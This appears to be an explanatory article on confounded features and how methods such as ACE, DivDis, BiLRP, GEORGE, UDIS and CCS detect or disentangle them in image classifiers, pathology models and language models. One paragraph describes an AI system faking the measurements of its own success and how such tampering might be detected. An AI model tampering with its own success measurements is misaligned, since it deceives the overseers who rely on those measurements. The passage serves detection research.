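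The networks in these experiments are small by current standards, mostly ResNets with 18 or 50 layers. Hermann and colleagues saw a similar reliance on backgrounds in networks pretrained on ImageNet, but larger models trained on more varied data may behave differently.

### When colour and class coincide completely

All of these corrections depend on exceptions in the labelled data. If every labelled cat is in colour and every labelled dog in greyscale, there is nothing to oversample, two of the four groups are empty, and no balanced set exists for retraining the final layer. Even if the rules can use only colour and animal, four of them fit all the labels:

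| Rule for "cat" | Colour cat | Greyscale dog | Colour dog | Greyscale cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a cat | cat | dog | dog | cat |
| Is in colour | cat | dog | cat | dog |
| Either is true | cat | dog | cat | cat |
| Both are true | cat | dog | dog | dog |

The labelled photographs fall only in the first two columns, where all the rules agree. A network trained on them will probably learn the rule that uses the most available feature, but that rule fits the labels no better than the others.

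Several methods therefore learn more than one rule. They need unlabelled photographs that include some colour dogs or greyscale cats. The network has two outputs, called heads, which must both match the labels but disagree on some of the unlabelled photographs. The user can then choose between the heads.

Lee, Yao and Finn proposed one such method, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). Training minimises

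Σ [ ℓ(y | x, θ₁) + ℓ(y | x, θ₂) ] + λ I(ŷ₁; ŷ₂)

The sum measures how badly the two heads fit the labels on the labelled photographs. The second term is the mutual information between the heads' predictions ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ on the unlabelled photographs, weighted by λ. In a second stage, a few labelled examples from the new data are used to select the better head.

DivDis works best when colour and animal are independent in the unlabelled photographs. In the balanced pile, the colour rule and the animal rule have zero mutual information, so the penalty is as low as possible. If the kennel club pile is used without its labels, the two rules have 0.53 bits of mutual information, and training can lower the penalty by moving one head away from the correct rule.

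D-BAT, a similar method by Pagliardini and colleagues, penalises the heads for every unlabelled photograph on which they agree. It suits a set of unlabelled photographs that are all colour dogs or greyscale cats. In any other set, the colour rule and the animal rule agree on some photographs, and D-BAT penalises heads that have learned these rules for that agreement.

### Selective disagreement

Daniels and colleagues designed ACE to avoid both problems. They call the share of unlabelled items on which the rules conflict the mix rate, which is 50% in the balanced pile and 10% in the kennel club pile. The user has to supply only a lower bound for it. For two heads, the loss on the unlabelled photographs is

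(1/k) Σ over A [ ℓ(cat | xᵢ, θ₁) + ℓ(dog | xᵢ, θ₂) ] + (1/k) Σ over B [ ℓ(dog | xⱼ, θ₁) + ℓ(cat | xⱼ, θ₂) ]

Set A contains the k photographs with the highest probability, under the current heads, that head 1 predicts "cat" and head 2 predicts "dog". Set B is the same with the predictions swapped. Training makes the heads more confident in their disagreement on these photographs and leaves out the rest. This enlarges small accidental differences between the heads. Daniels and colleagues raise k gradually from zero so that these early guesses have less influence.

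In the kennel club pile, a lower bound of 10% gives k = 20, since the 40 conflicts are split evenly between the two sets. The pile has exactly 20 colour dogs and 20 greyscale cats, so the colour rule and the animal rule together can reach a loss of zero. They can also reach it in the balanced pile, because the 20 photographs in each set are still genuine conflicts. If the user sets the lower bound to 50%, k is 100. In the kennel club pile, each set then has to include at least 80 photographs on which the correct rules agree, so the loss penalises the correct answer. Daniels and colleagues prove more generally that the correct rules minimise the loss as long as the lower bound for each kind of conflict is no higher than its true rate.

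Requiring both kinds of conflict also excludes a misleading pair of rules, "either is true" and "both are true". These rules fit the labels and disagree on every colour dog and greyscale cat, but always in the same direction, so they can't fill both sets. For datasets in which one kind of conflict is much rarer than the other, Daniels and colleagues use a variant that picks the most likely conflicts of either kind, but it doesn't exclude this pair.

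They tested the methods on six datasets in which two features coincided perfectly in the labelled data. One of them combined pictures of cars with a handwritten 0 and pictures of trucks with a 1. In the unlabelled data, they varied the mix rate from 10% to 100%. The results, averaged over the datasets, mostly followed the theory:

- ACE with a lower bound of 10% did best when the mix rate was 10%.
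- ACE with a lower bound of 50% did best at mix rates of 50% and above, but badly below that.
- DivDis performed best at 50%, and D-BAT at 100%.

The researchers used test labels to match each head to a feature, so the experiment shows whether the methods learned the right rules, but not whether a user could have identified them.

They also ran the methods on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, whose labelled images include exceptions. The heads received only labels for the birds, and one of them had to discover the background:

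| Method | Birds, average | Birds, worst group | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| ACE, lower bound 10% | 88.9% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| ACE, lower bound 50% | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% | 68.7% |

With the higher lower bound, ACE was clearly better than DivDis at finding the background. On the worst group of birds, the two methods differed by about 3 points, which is less than the 8-point variation reported for DivDis. The two versions of ACE differed by 17 points on that group, so its performance there depends heavily on the lower bound.

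A user who doesn't know the mix rate could try several lower bounds and keep the highest one that doesn't noticeably increase the loss on held-out data. In the experiments, this gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on realistic ones. But Daniels and colleagues chose the threshold for a noticeable increase knowing the correct answers, and they call that threshold ad hoc. They also warn that the heads may learn to disagree about something unrelated to either feature, because the loss rewards any disagreement that doesn't reduce accuracy on the labelled data.

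Perfect coincidence also arises when an AI system could tamper with the measurements of its own success. In the trusted training examples, good measurements always mean a good outcome, so the labels can't separate the two. In other examples, the system may have faked the measurements. ACE and DivDis both did better than simple baselines at telling real successes from fake ones on two benchmarks, but the best method was a classifier trained to recognise tampering from cases where the measurements contradicted each other. ACE doesn't need such cases, so it might still work on a system whose tampering never produces contradictory measurements.

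### Unlabelled images show which features come apart

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview, Armstrong, who helped develop ACE, describes images of faces with a word written on them. In the labelled images, every smiling face is marked "happy" and every unsmiling face is marked "sad". A network trained on these images might learn to recognise expressions or merely to read the text. The unlabelled images include smiling faces marked "sad" and unsmiling ones marked "happy". The HappyFaces benchmark requires an algorithm to learn both classifiers from these images, one for the expression and one for the text.

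Armstrong's other example shows why the unlabelled images are necessary. Each labelled image has two handwritten digits, one above the other, either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a classifier could use hundreds. For example, the left curve of the upper zero also separates the two classes, and so does its right curve.

Even if each digit is divided into only a left and a right half, each taken from either a zero or a one, an image with two digits has 16 possible combinations of halves. The labelled images contain only two of these. A rule can assign either label to each of the other 14, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different rules fit the labels perfectly.

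If the unlabelled images contain a zero above a one and a one above a zero, only two of the 14 combinations matter. On these images, the 16,384 rules behave in only four ways: they follow the upper digit, the lower digit, either or both. It makes no difference whether a rule uses the left or the right half of a digit, because the two halves still coincide. If the unlabelled images instead combined the left half of a zero with the right half of a one, the choice would be between left and right. Armstrong concludes that the unlabelled data show which features no longer coincide, and therefore which rules are worth distinguishing.

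Labels on colour cats and greyscale dogs don't show which rule the user wants. If the only candidates are the colour rule and the animal rule, one correct label on a colour dog decides between them. Choosing among all four rules in the table also takes a correct label on a greyscale cat. If one label in ten is wrong, a single label favours the rule it matches by only 9 to 1, but three labels that agree favour it by 729 to 1.

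Two trained heads make these labels easier to collect, because the user can pick photographs on which the heads disagree. In a pile with a mix rate of 10%, someone who picks photographs at random must label ten on average to reach the first informative one.

The correct label for such an image depends on the user's purpose. A smiling face marked "sad" should be labelled "happy" if the user wants to recognise emotions and "sad" if the user wants to read text.

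## How do confounded features enter real datasets, and how are they found?

Confounded features usually enter a dataset through how people collect the data, for example when they merge two archives. A test set from the same collection has the same correlation, so a model that relies on the confounded feature can still score well on it. Researchers find such features by tracing a network's output back to the input pixels, or by checking whether its representation groups images by origin.

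### How the correlations arise

The correlation between colour and animal in the kennel club pile came from merging two sources. The same thing happened with chest X-rays early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers had few images of infected patients and combined them with large older archives. An archive that ended in 2015 contains no cases of COVID-19, so every visible difference between the old and new images correlates with the disease.

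Recording equipment also leaves traces in the data. Laboratories use different chemicals and machines to stain and scan slices of tissue. Filiot and colleagues put the same slides through different stains and scanners and found that neural networks' representations of them varied substantially. Hospitals differ in many such ways, and one model used these differences as a shortcut. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin machine learning research institute, the model confidently classified clearly malignant tissue as normal because the sample came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue.

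What people choose to photograph can have the same effect, even when the equipment is the same. Anglers like to be photographed with their catch, so ImageNet's pictures of tench and coho salmon often include a person, while its pictures of many other fish rarely do. Publishers and annotators also add marks to images. Several of ImageNet's garbage truck photos have a logo printed in the lower left corner, and doctors often leave a ruler or ink marks in photographs of skin lesions.

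### X-rays from two archives

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) recreated the COVID-19 case in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its owner. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, but the figures below are from the August 2024 preprint.

The dataset combined 2,597 chest X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collected between 1992 and 2015 with 535 from a public collection on GitHub. Of the GitHub X-rays, 342 came from patients with COVID-19 and 193 from patients without it. PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images and their captions, turned each X-ray into a representation. A linear classifier then learned to detect COVID-19 from these representations. No patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

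| Test images | Number | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 140 | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub only | 95 | 75.2% | 40% |
| NIH only | 45 | 100% | 0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on patients with and without the disease. The NIH images include only patients without it.

The 40% rate comes from only 25 GitHub patients without COVID-19, ten of whom the classifier wrongly flagged, so the true rate could be from about 23% to 59%. The difference between the archives is much more certain. The classifier wrongly flagged none of the 45 NIH patients. If the source made no difference, the probability that all ten false alarms would fall among the GitHub patients would be less than 1 in 100,000.

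A rule based only on image source, calling every GitHub image positive and every other image negative, would have had a balanced accuracy of 82% on this test. It would have been right on all 70 positive images and 45 of the 70 negative ones. The classifier's 88.6% is only slightly better. On the GitHub images alone, where the source rule would score 50%, the classifier reached 75.2%, so it had learned something besides the source, though not necessarily about lungs.

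Kauffmann and colleagues also mapped the representations with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a plane. On this map, the representations clustered more by archive than by disease.

### How BiLRP traces similarity to pixels

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to see why PubMedCLIP represented certain X-rays as similar. BiLRP divides the similarity of two images among pairs of their pixels. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which explains a single number that a network computes. LRP works backwards from that number through the layers, dividing each unit's share of the number among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until the whole number has been divided among the pixels.

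If Φ(x) and Φ(x′) are the representations of two images, their similarity is the dot product

y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′)

where k runs over the entries of the representation. BiLRP then works in steps:

1. For each entry k, use LRP to divide Φₖ(x) among the pixels of the first image and Φₖ(x′) among those of the second.
2. Multiply the score of every pixel in the first image by the score of every pixel in the second.
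3. Add these products over all entries k, which gives one number for each pair of pixels.
4. Combine neighbouring pixels into patches, discard pairs with values near zero, and draw lines between the patches that remain.

The last step is needed because a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so two such images have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels.

Suppose two photographs of cats both have a date stamp in the corner. In each, the first entry of the representation gets 3 from the stamp and 1 from the cat, and the second entry gets 0 from the stamp and 1 from the cat. Both representations are then (4, 1), and the similarity is 4 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 17:

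| | Stamp in second image | Cat in second image |
|---|---|---|
| Stamp in first image | 9 | 3 |
| Cat in first image | 3 | 2 |

The network is right that the photographs are similar, but pairs that include a stamp account for 15 of the 17 units.

In the X-rays, the similarity between COVID-19 patients came mainly from written annotations on the images. Ordinary LRP showed that the classifier used annotations too. NIH images tend to have an annotation in the upper right corner, which the classifier treated as evidence against COVID-19. The GitHub images of patients without the disease have different annotations, which helps explain the false alarms.

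BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* traces this reliance on text to CLIP, from which PubMedCLIP was adapted. Other models adapted from CLIP could inherit it.

BiLRP doesn't require anyone to know which archive an image came from, or even to suspect that the archives differ. But a person has to look at the lines and recognise that the regions they connect are irrelevant. The method also explains one pair of images at a time, so the published examples don't show how common the problem is.

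### Trucks with logos and fish with people

Kauffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with ordinary photographs and three general-purpose networks: CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Barlow Twins, like SimCLR, learns by matching altered copies of an image. The researchers trained linear classifiers on each network's representation to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish from ImageNet. They then added a logo like the one on the garbage trucks to every truck image in the test set, and also tested the fish images with and without people separately:

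| Network | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The logo clearly affected CLIP. Of its errors on the altered images, 55.1% were trucks of other kinds that it classified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other networks. BiLRP had pointed to the logo beforehand, and this experiment confirmed that the logo changed the predictions. (The supplement's text gives slightly different accuracies for the original truck images than its tables, such as 86.6% for CLIP.)

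Kauffmann and colleagues largely solved the problem by deleting the five channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. This raised accuracy on the images with logos to 85.0%. Deleting 20 channels reduced accuracy to 81.2%, with or without the logo.

The results for fish are harder to interpret. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched images of fish by people's faces, and that SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by people's bodies. But all four networks scored lower on both groups of fish images than on the full test set. If the test set had simply been split in two, the overall accuracy would lie between those of the two parts. Kauffmann and colleagues had reweighted the classes in the group with people so that a person's presence would no longer predict the kind of fish. This also changed how much the difficult classes counted.

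The network trained with labels is a fairer comparison, because the same reweighting applied to it. It lost 2.0 points on images with people, while CLIP lost 2.7, SimCLR 3.6 and Barlow Twins 7.5. Only Barlow Twins clearly lost more. The errors support the explanation for SimCLR too. In more than 70% of their errors, SimCLR and Barlow Twins predicted one of the six kinds of fish that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the network trained with labels.

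### Does the learning method or the data cause the effect?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come more from the learning method than from the data. Captions often repeat the words visible in a picture, so recognizing those words helps CLIP match images with captions. A person in the middle of an image is likely to appear in both crops that SimCLR or Barlow Twins has to match.

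The truck results fit this explanation, because the same logo misled CLIP but not the other two models. But CLIP also learned from different data, a large collection of captioned images from the internet, so the method, the data or both could explain the difference. Training each method on the same images would isolate the effect of the method.

Their experiment with manufacturing defects comes closer to such a test. They built a simple detector that compares a product image with images of intact products and raises an alarm if it is too far from all of them. The original images contained fine noise because the software had shrunk them crudely. When the researchers switched to better software, which produced smoother images, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. The noise had been adding to every image's distance, so without it, many defective products fell below the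 alarm threshold.

The drop depended on how the detector measured distance. It added up the differences between pixels, each raised to a power p. The table gives the average F1 score over five products, a measure that penalises both missed defects and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector:

| Power p | Original images | Smoother images | Smoother images, blur added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
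| 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Suppose a defect changes one pixel by 10, and noise changes 1,000 pixels by 0.1 each. With p = 1, the defect contributes 10 to the distance and the noise 100. With p = 2, the defect contributes 100 and the noise 10, and with p = 4 the noise contributes almost nothing. The images are the same in each case, so the detector's design affects how much it depends on noise. Blurring all images, including the training images, removed the noise and restored the score.

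Noise in this experiment is irrelevant to the task because it occurs on both intact and defective products. The data matter more for a confounded feature, because the way they were collected determines whether the feature is correlated with the label. The learning method largely determines how salient the feature is. PubMedCLIP's sensitivity to text made it easy for the classifier to use the annotations, but these predicted COVID-19 only because they differed between the two archives and all the positive cases came from one of them.

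### Tissue samples grouped by hospital

In pathology, developers train large networks, called foundation models, on millions of unlabelled microscope images of tissue. Other researchers then use the representations these models produce to detect cancer or identify its type. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested whether these representations group images by disease or by hospital.

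They used 2,000 small images of five types of cancer from five medical centres, 100 for each of the 20 available combinations. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar representations and calculated a robustness index:

R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same centre)

Each number is a total over all images, and a neighbour that shares the cancer type and the centre counts toward both. An index above 1 means that cancer type influences similarity more than the centre does.

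de Jong and colleagues write that the index would tend to infinity for a representation organised entirely by biology and blind to the centre. In their data it would be only about 4, because a quarter of the neighbours with the same cancer type would come from the same centre by chance. A representation organised only by centre would score about 0.25.

Of the ten foundation models they tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1. The table lists four of them, along with the accuracy of a linear probe for cancer type and for centre:

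| Model | Robustness index | Cancer type | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 78.6% | 95.7% |

The probe could still identify the centre with 95.7% accuracy from a shortened version of Virchow2's representation. Like shape in MAE's representation of Clevr-4, the centre is encoded even though it doesn't dominate the distances, and a classifier trained on the representation can use it.

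The centre also affected diagnoses. When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer type, de Jong and colleagues checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. They did this for breast and colon cancer, which each had images from all five centres. If the centre had no effect, 20% of the misleading neighbours would have come from the same centre as the misclassified image. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

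*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) extended this work into PathoROB, a public benchmark with about 100,000 images covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. It measures the robustness index, how the representation clusters overall, and how much accuracy drops in later tasks. All 20 models tested had robustness deficits, and probes could identify the centre with 88–98% accuracy. On lymph node images from two hospitals, Phikon-v2's representation separated the hospitals first, while Virchow2's mainly separated normal tissue from tumours.

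Models trained with both images and text reports were among the most robust, and *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) found the same for two such models. This is probably because reports describe the tissue and not the scanner. When the 2026 study strengthened the correlation between centre and label, accuracy fell, although the two models trained with text remained robust on breast cancer.

Other results are more encouraging. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, applied eleven realistic alterations to tissue images and found twelve foundation models consistently more robust than older convolutional networks, although the largest models were little better than medium-sized ones. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested controlled changes of stain and scanner on soft tissue tumours and found that several foundation models performed well,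 particularly when their training included a few slides with varied stains. Both results are compatible with the findings about centres, because a classifier can be robust to a change of stain and still use the stain as a shortcut when it is correlated with the diagnosis.

An average index can also hide a model's weaknesses. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a score for individual images and finds that models with similar median scores can differ considerably in their worst cases.

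### When correction removes real biology

Researchers can correct for differences between hospitals by adjusting the colours of all images to a common standard, or by adjusting their representations afterwards so that those from different hospitals overlap. Kömen and colleagues found that such corrections considerably reduced the risk of errors but did not eliminate it. These corrections do not require retraining the foundation model. Retraining is also possible, and *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes an attempt with ten models.

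Biologists have a similar problem with single-cell data, which record how active thousands of genes are in each cell. Laboratories process cells in batches, and differences in chemicals, machines or handling can make cells of the same type look different. Without correction for these batch effects, a clustering algorithm may group the cells by batch instead of type. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* lists correction methods for such data, including ComBat and Harmony, and warns that technical and biological variation are hard to tell apart.

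The simplest correction subtracts each batch's mean. With the four kinds of photograph at (±3, ±1), this means subtracting the mean of each colour group, as in the earlier example of non-redundant clustering. In the balanced pile, cats and dogs remain 2 units apart. In the kennel club pile, however, the colour photographs are mostly cats, so their mean on the animal axis is 0.8, and subtracting it removes part of the difference between the animals:

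| Pile | Average distance between cats and dogs after correction |
|---|---|
| Balanced (100 of each kind) | 2 |
| Kennel club (180 and 20) | 0.72 |
| Colour and animal coincide | 0 |

If a laboratory processes all the patients in one batch and all the healthy volunteers in another, correcting for batch also removes the average effect of the disease. No calculation can separate the two effects from these data alone. The laboratory can prevent this by including both groups in every batch, but it has to do so before processing the samples.

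Hospital data rarely come from such a clean design. De Jong and colleagues point out that hospitals treat different groups of patients, so cancer risk is probably correlated with the hospital. They therefore doubt that anyone can completely remove the hospital's influence afterwards without distorting medical information.

### Why a held-out test misses the problem

Developers usually test the finished model on a randomly chosen part of their data that they set aside. Random selection preserves the correlation, so if someone sets aside 80 photographs from the kennel club pile, the rule "colour means cat" will still be right on about 90% of them. A larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of that figure.

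Splitting the data by patient, as Kauffmann and colleagues did, prevents a model from scoring well by recognising individual patients, but data from both archives still appear in the training and test sets. A test on data from a new hospital would be more informative if it included people with and without the disease. The NIH archive could not have served as this test because it could have been used to measure only how often the classifier raises false alarms, not how many cases it misses.

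Researchers can also calculate accuracy separately for each source, which is how the 40% false positive rate was found. This works only if someone has recorded the source and suspects that it matters.

### Finding hidden groups by clustering

Clustering can reveal groups that nobody has recorded. For example, grouping images of cats and dogs by colour won't separate the two species, but it's very useful for finding which colours of dog a classifier mislabels.

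Sohoni and colleagues used this idea in their 2020 method, GEORGE. It trains a classifier in the usual way, then clusters the network's representations within each class. In the kennel club pile, colour should be one of the main differences left among the cats, so clustering should separate the 180 colour cats from the 20 greyscale ones, and split the dogs in the same way. GEORGE then retrains the classifier with a group-robust method, using the clusters as the groups.

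GEORGE needs class labels but not colour labels. It fails if the representation doesn't separate the hidden groups, or if it separates the cats more strongly by something else, such as whether the picture was taken indoors or outdoors. If all cats are in colour and all dogs in greyscale, clustering within a class can't find a colour split because neither class contains both kinds of image.

SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, clusters explanations instead of representations. For each image of a class, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to make a heatmap of the pixels that supported the classifier's decision. It then groups similar heatmaps, and a person examines a few images from each group. In a well-known photo dataset, this revealed that a classifier recognised many horses by a source tag in the corner of the image.

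SpRAy doesn't depend on the classifier making errors, so it can expose a shortcut that works perfectly on the available data. However, a heatmap shows only where the evidence is. That makes a tag in a corner easy to spot, but colour covers the whole image. A classifier might use the colour of a cat's fur, and its heatmap would still look correct because it highlights the cat.

A third method looks for clusters with many errors. Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *UDIS*, start with a trained classifier and a labelled test set:

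1. Take the representation of each test image from the layer just before the output.
2. Start with every image as its own cluster, and keep merging the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variance within clusters.
3. Choose the level of this tree with the highest silhouette score, which measures how much closer images are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. Clusters must contain between 5 and 100 images.
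4. Keep clusters whose accuracy is less than two thirds of the overall accuracy, and list the worst first.
5. Show the user each cluster with heatmaps, next to a similar cluster on which the classifier does well.

Krishnakumar and colleagues tested UDIS on a classifier that recognised smiles in celebrity photographs with 92% accuracy. UDIS found one group of images in which the classifier had focused on an object above the person's head, and another in which it had focused on the area around the collarbone. They then trained a second classifier on data in which black hair was correlated with smiling. Its overall accuracy of 93% gave no sign of the problem, but the heatmaps for the worst clusters were centred on the hair. On a collection of everyday scenes, UDIS found that a classifier predicted cups wherever there was a screen, and beds wherever there was a teddy bear.

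These findings are examples that people judged by eye, and the study doesn't measure how many known shortcuts UDIS misses. Some clusters will be flagged by chance, because a classifier with 92% accuracy would fall below the threshold in about 5% of groups of five images even if its errors were spread at random. Krishnakumar and colleagues also acknowledge that a cluster may just contain difficult images, and that UDIS finds only correlations that reduce accuracy on the test set.

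This last limit is serious for confounded features because they often raise accuracy on data from the same source. UDIS could find the colour dogs in the kennel club pile because the colour rule misclassifies them. In a pile where colour always matches the animal, the rule makes no mistakes, so UDIS has no low-accuracy cluster to find.

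## Does the same failure occur when truth is sought in language models without labels?

Yes, methods that search a language model for truth without labels often find a more salient feature instead, such as a character's opinion or a statement's political leaning. On standard benchmarks, the best of these methods are nearly as accurate as training on correct labels, but their accuracy can fall sharply when the text contains a strong competing feature, even if the user specifies the desired feature in the prompt.

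A language model learns to predict text, and some of that text is wrong. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and that a model trained on human ratings may produce errors the raters can't detect. Labels don't solve this for questions that people can't answer reliably. But knowing which statements are true helps predict text, so a model's representation may separate true statements from false ones even when its output is wrong. The paper aims to find that separation without relying on anyone's answers.

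### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues proposed a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which works in steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" (x⁺) and once answered "No" (x⁻). Exactly one of the two versions is true.
2. Run both versions through the language model and record its representation of each.
3. Subtract the mean of all the "Yes" representations from each of them, and do the same for the "No" representations. Otherwise the clearest difference between the two versions would be the answer word itself.
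4. Fit a linear probe that turns each representation into a probability p that the version is true.
5. Average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and answer "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

Linear probes normally need labels, but CCS fits its probe by minimising this loss, averaged over all questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the probabilities of the two versions add up to 1, as those of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises probes that give neither version a low probability. The loss is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, and zero when one is 1 and the other is 0.

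The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and kept the more accurate one, which uses a little information from the labels. They suggest that conjunctions could settle this without labels, presumably because a true claim joined to a false one by "and" is false.

They tested CCS on ten datasets of questions. The averages below cover five language models:

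| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 67.2% |
| First principal component of the differences | 70.1% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

The method in the second row takes the difference between the two normalised representations for each question, then uses PCA to split the questions along the direction in which these differences vary most. Its success led Burns and colleagues to suggest that truth is a salient feature in language models.

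Another test put wrongly answered questions before each prompt. One model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This may not show that CCS can find the truth when the output is wrong, because the models behaved similarly when the added questions had correct answers. The prompts may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual.

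### Many features satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions is consistent in this way. Burns and colleagues had expected this of few features other than truth.

For any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. If h is 1 when the question contains the letter "e" and 0 otherwise, the probe answers "Yes" to every question with an "e" and "No" to all the others.

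Their second theorem applies to any probe, however imperfect. Suppose a probe gives the two versions of a question the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. Its consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, and it answers "Yes". Replacing each probability p by 1 − p gives 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer to "No" but leaves the consistency loss at 0.01. The confidence loss also stays the same once Farquhar and colleagues correct it to treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. One can make this replacement for any selection of questions, so all 2⁴⁰⁰ ways of answering 400 questions can have the same loss.

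The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can't represent most of these rules, and which one it learns depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. That rule could still separate true statements from false ones, but the loss gives no reason to expect that. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the proof by Locatello and colleagues that disentangled factors can't be identified from unlabelled data.

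### Random words and a character's opinion

To see what CCS finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They appended "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, so the added word gave no information about the review.

With ordinary prompts, the methods classified the reviews well. On a model with 70 billion parameters, adding the words reduced the accuracy of CCS, PCA and k-means to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed". Many of the CCS probes separated the two words with 100% accuracy, but others did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

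Real datasets rarely have such a feature. In a more realistic test, the prompts included the opinion of Alice, a character described as an expert. Her opinion was positive or negative at random. The methods then predicted her opinion and failed to classify the reviews. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions was more resistant and showed a similarly clear effect only when Alice repeated her view several times.

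In a third test, Alice stated no opinion on the text. The prompt described her as someone who opposed capitalism and gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. On those texts, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while PCA and k-means usually gave the correct one.

The tests with Alice don't prove that the probes found a representation of what she believes. When she states her opinion, one version of each pair repeats her word and the other contradicts it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a feature recording only whether the version's word matches hers would produce the same result.

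CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. PCA does not use logical consistency, so the consistency loss probably contributes little to CCS's success. CCS seems to find whatever varies most between the two versions of a question, much as k-means groups photographs by whatever varies most among them.

### Why shared words don't cancel out

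Even when both versions of a review end in the same random word, the word can still affect the result when CCS compares them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that a model may represent combinations of features, so that the difference between "positive" and "negative" depends on that word.

For example, suppose two numbers describe the difference between the versions of each review. The first comes from the answer word and is 7 when "Banana" follows it and 1 when "Shed" does. The second is +1 if the positive version is true and −1 if it is false. CCS subtracts the mean, (4, 0), which leaves the reviews at (±3, ±1). These are the same four points as in the photograph example, with the random word in place of colour and truth in place of the animal.

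PCA then separates the data by the random word, just as it separated them by colour before. CCS also tends to find the word. If each version contributes half of the difference, a probe with a weight of 1 on the word gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, for a loss of 0.033. The same weight on truth gives 0.62 and 0.38, for a loss of 0.143. A probe for truth can also reach a loss of 0.033, but it needs a weight of 3. Training that starts from small weights usually reduces the loss faster along the more salient direction, which here is the word.

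Laurito and colleagues remove such features with a method called cluster normalisation:

1. Average the representations of the two versions of each question. One version is true and the other false, so truth should largely cancel out.
2. Cluster these averages. The clusters should follow features that both versions share, such as the random word.
3. Subtract the means within each cluster instead of over the whole dataset, and scale each cluster to unit variance.
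4. Apply CCS or PCA as before.

In the example, subtracting each word's mean leaves only truth, just as subtracting each colour group's mean left only the animal in the balanced pile. The spurious clusters are useful here because they show what to remove.

Laurito and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The last two rows use true and false claims about common misconceptions, without any distracting feature:

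| Test | Probe trained with labels | PCA | PCA, cluster-normalised | CCS | CCS, cluster-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 94% | 51% | 81% | 53% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | 85% | 68% | 69% | 56% | 77% |
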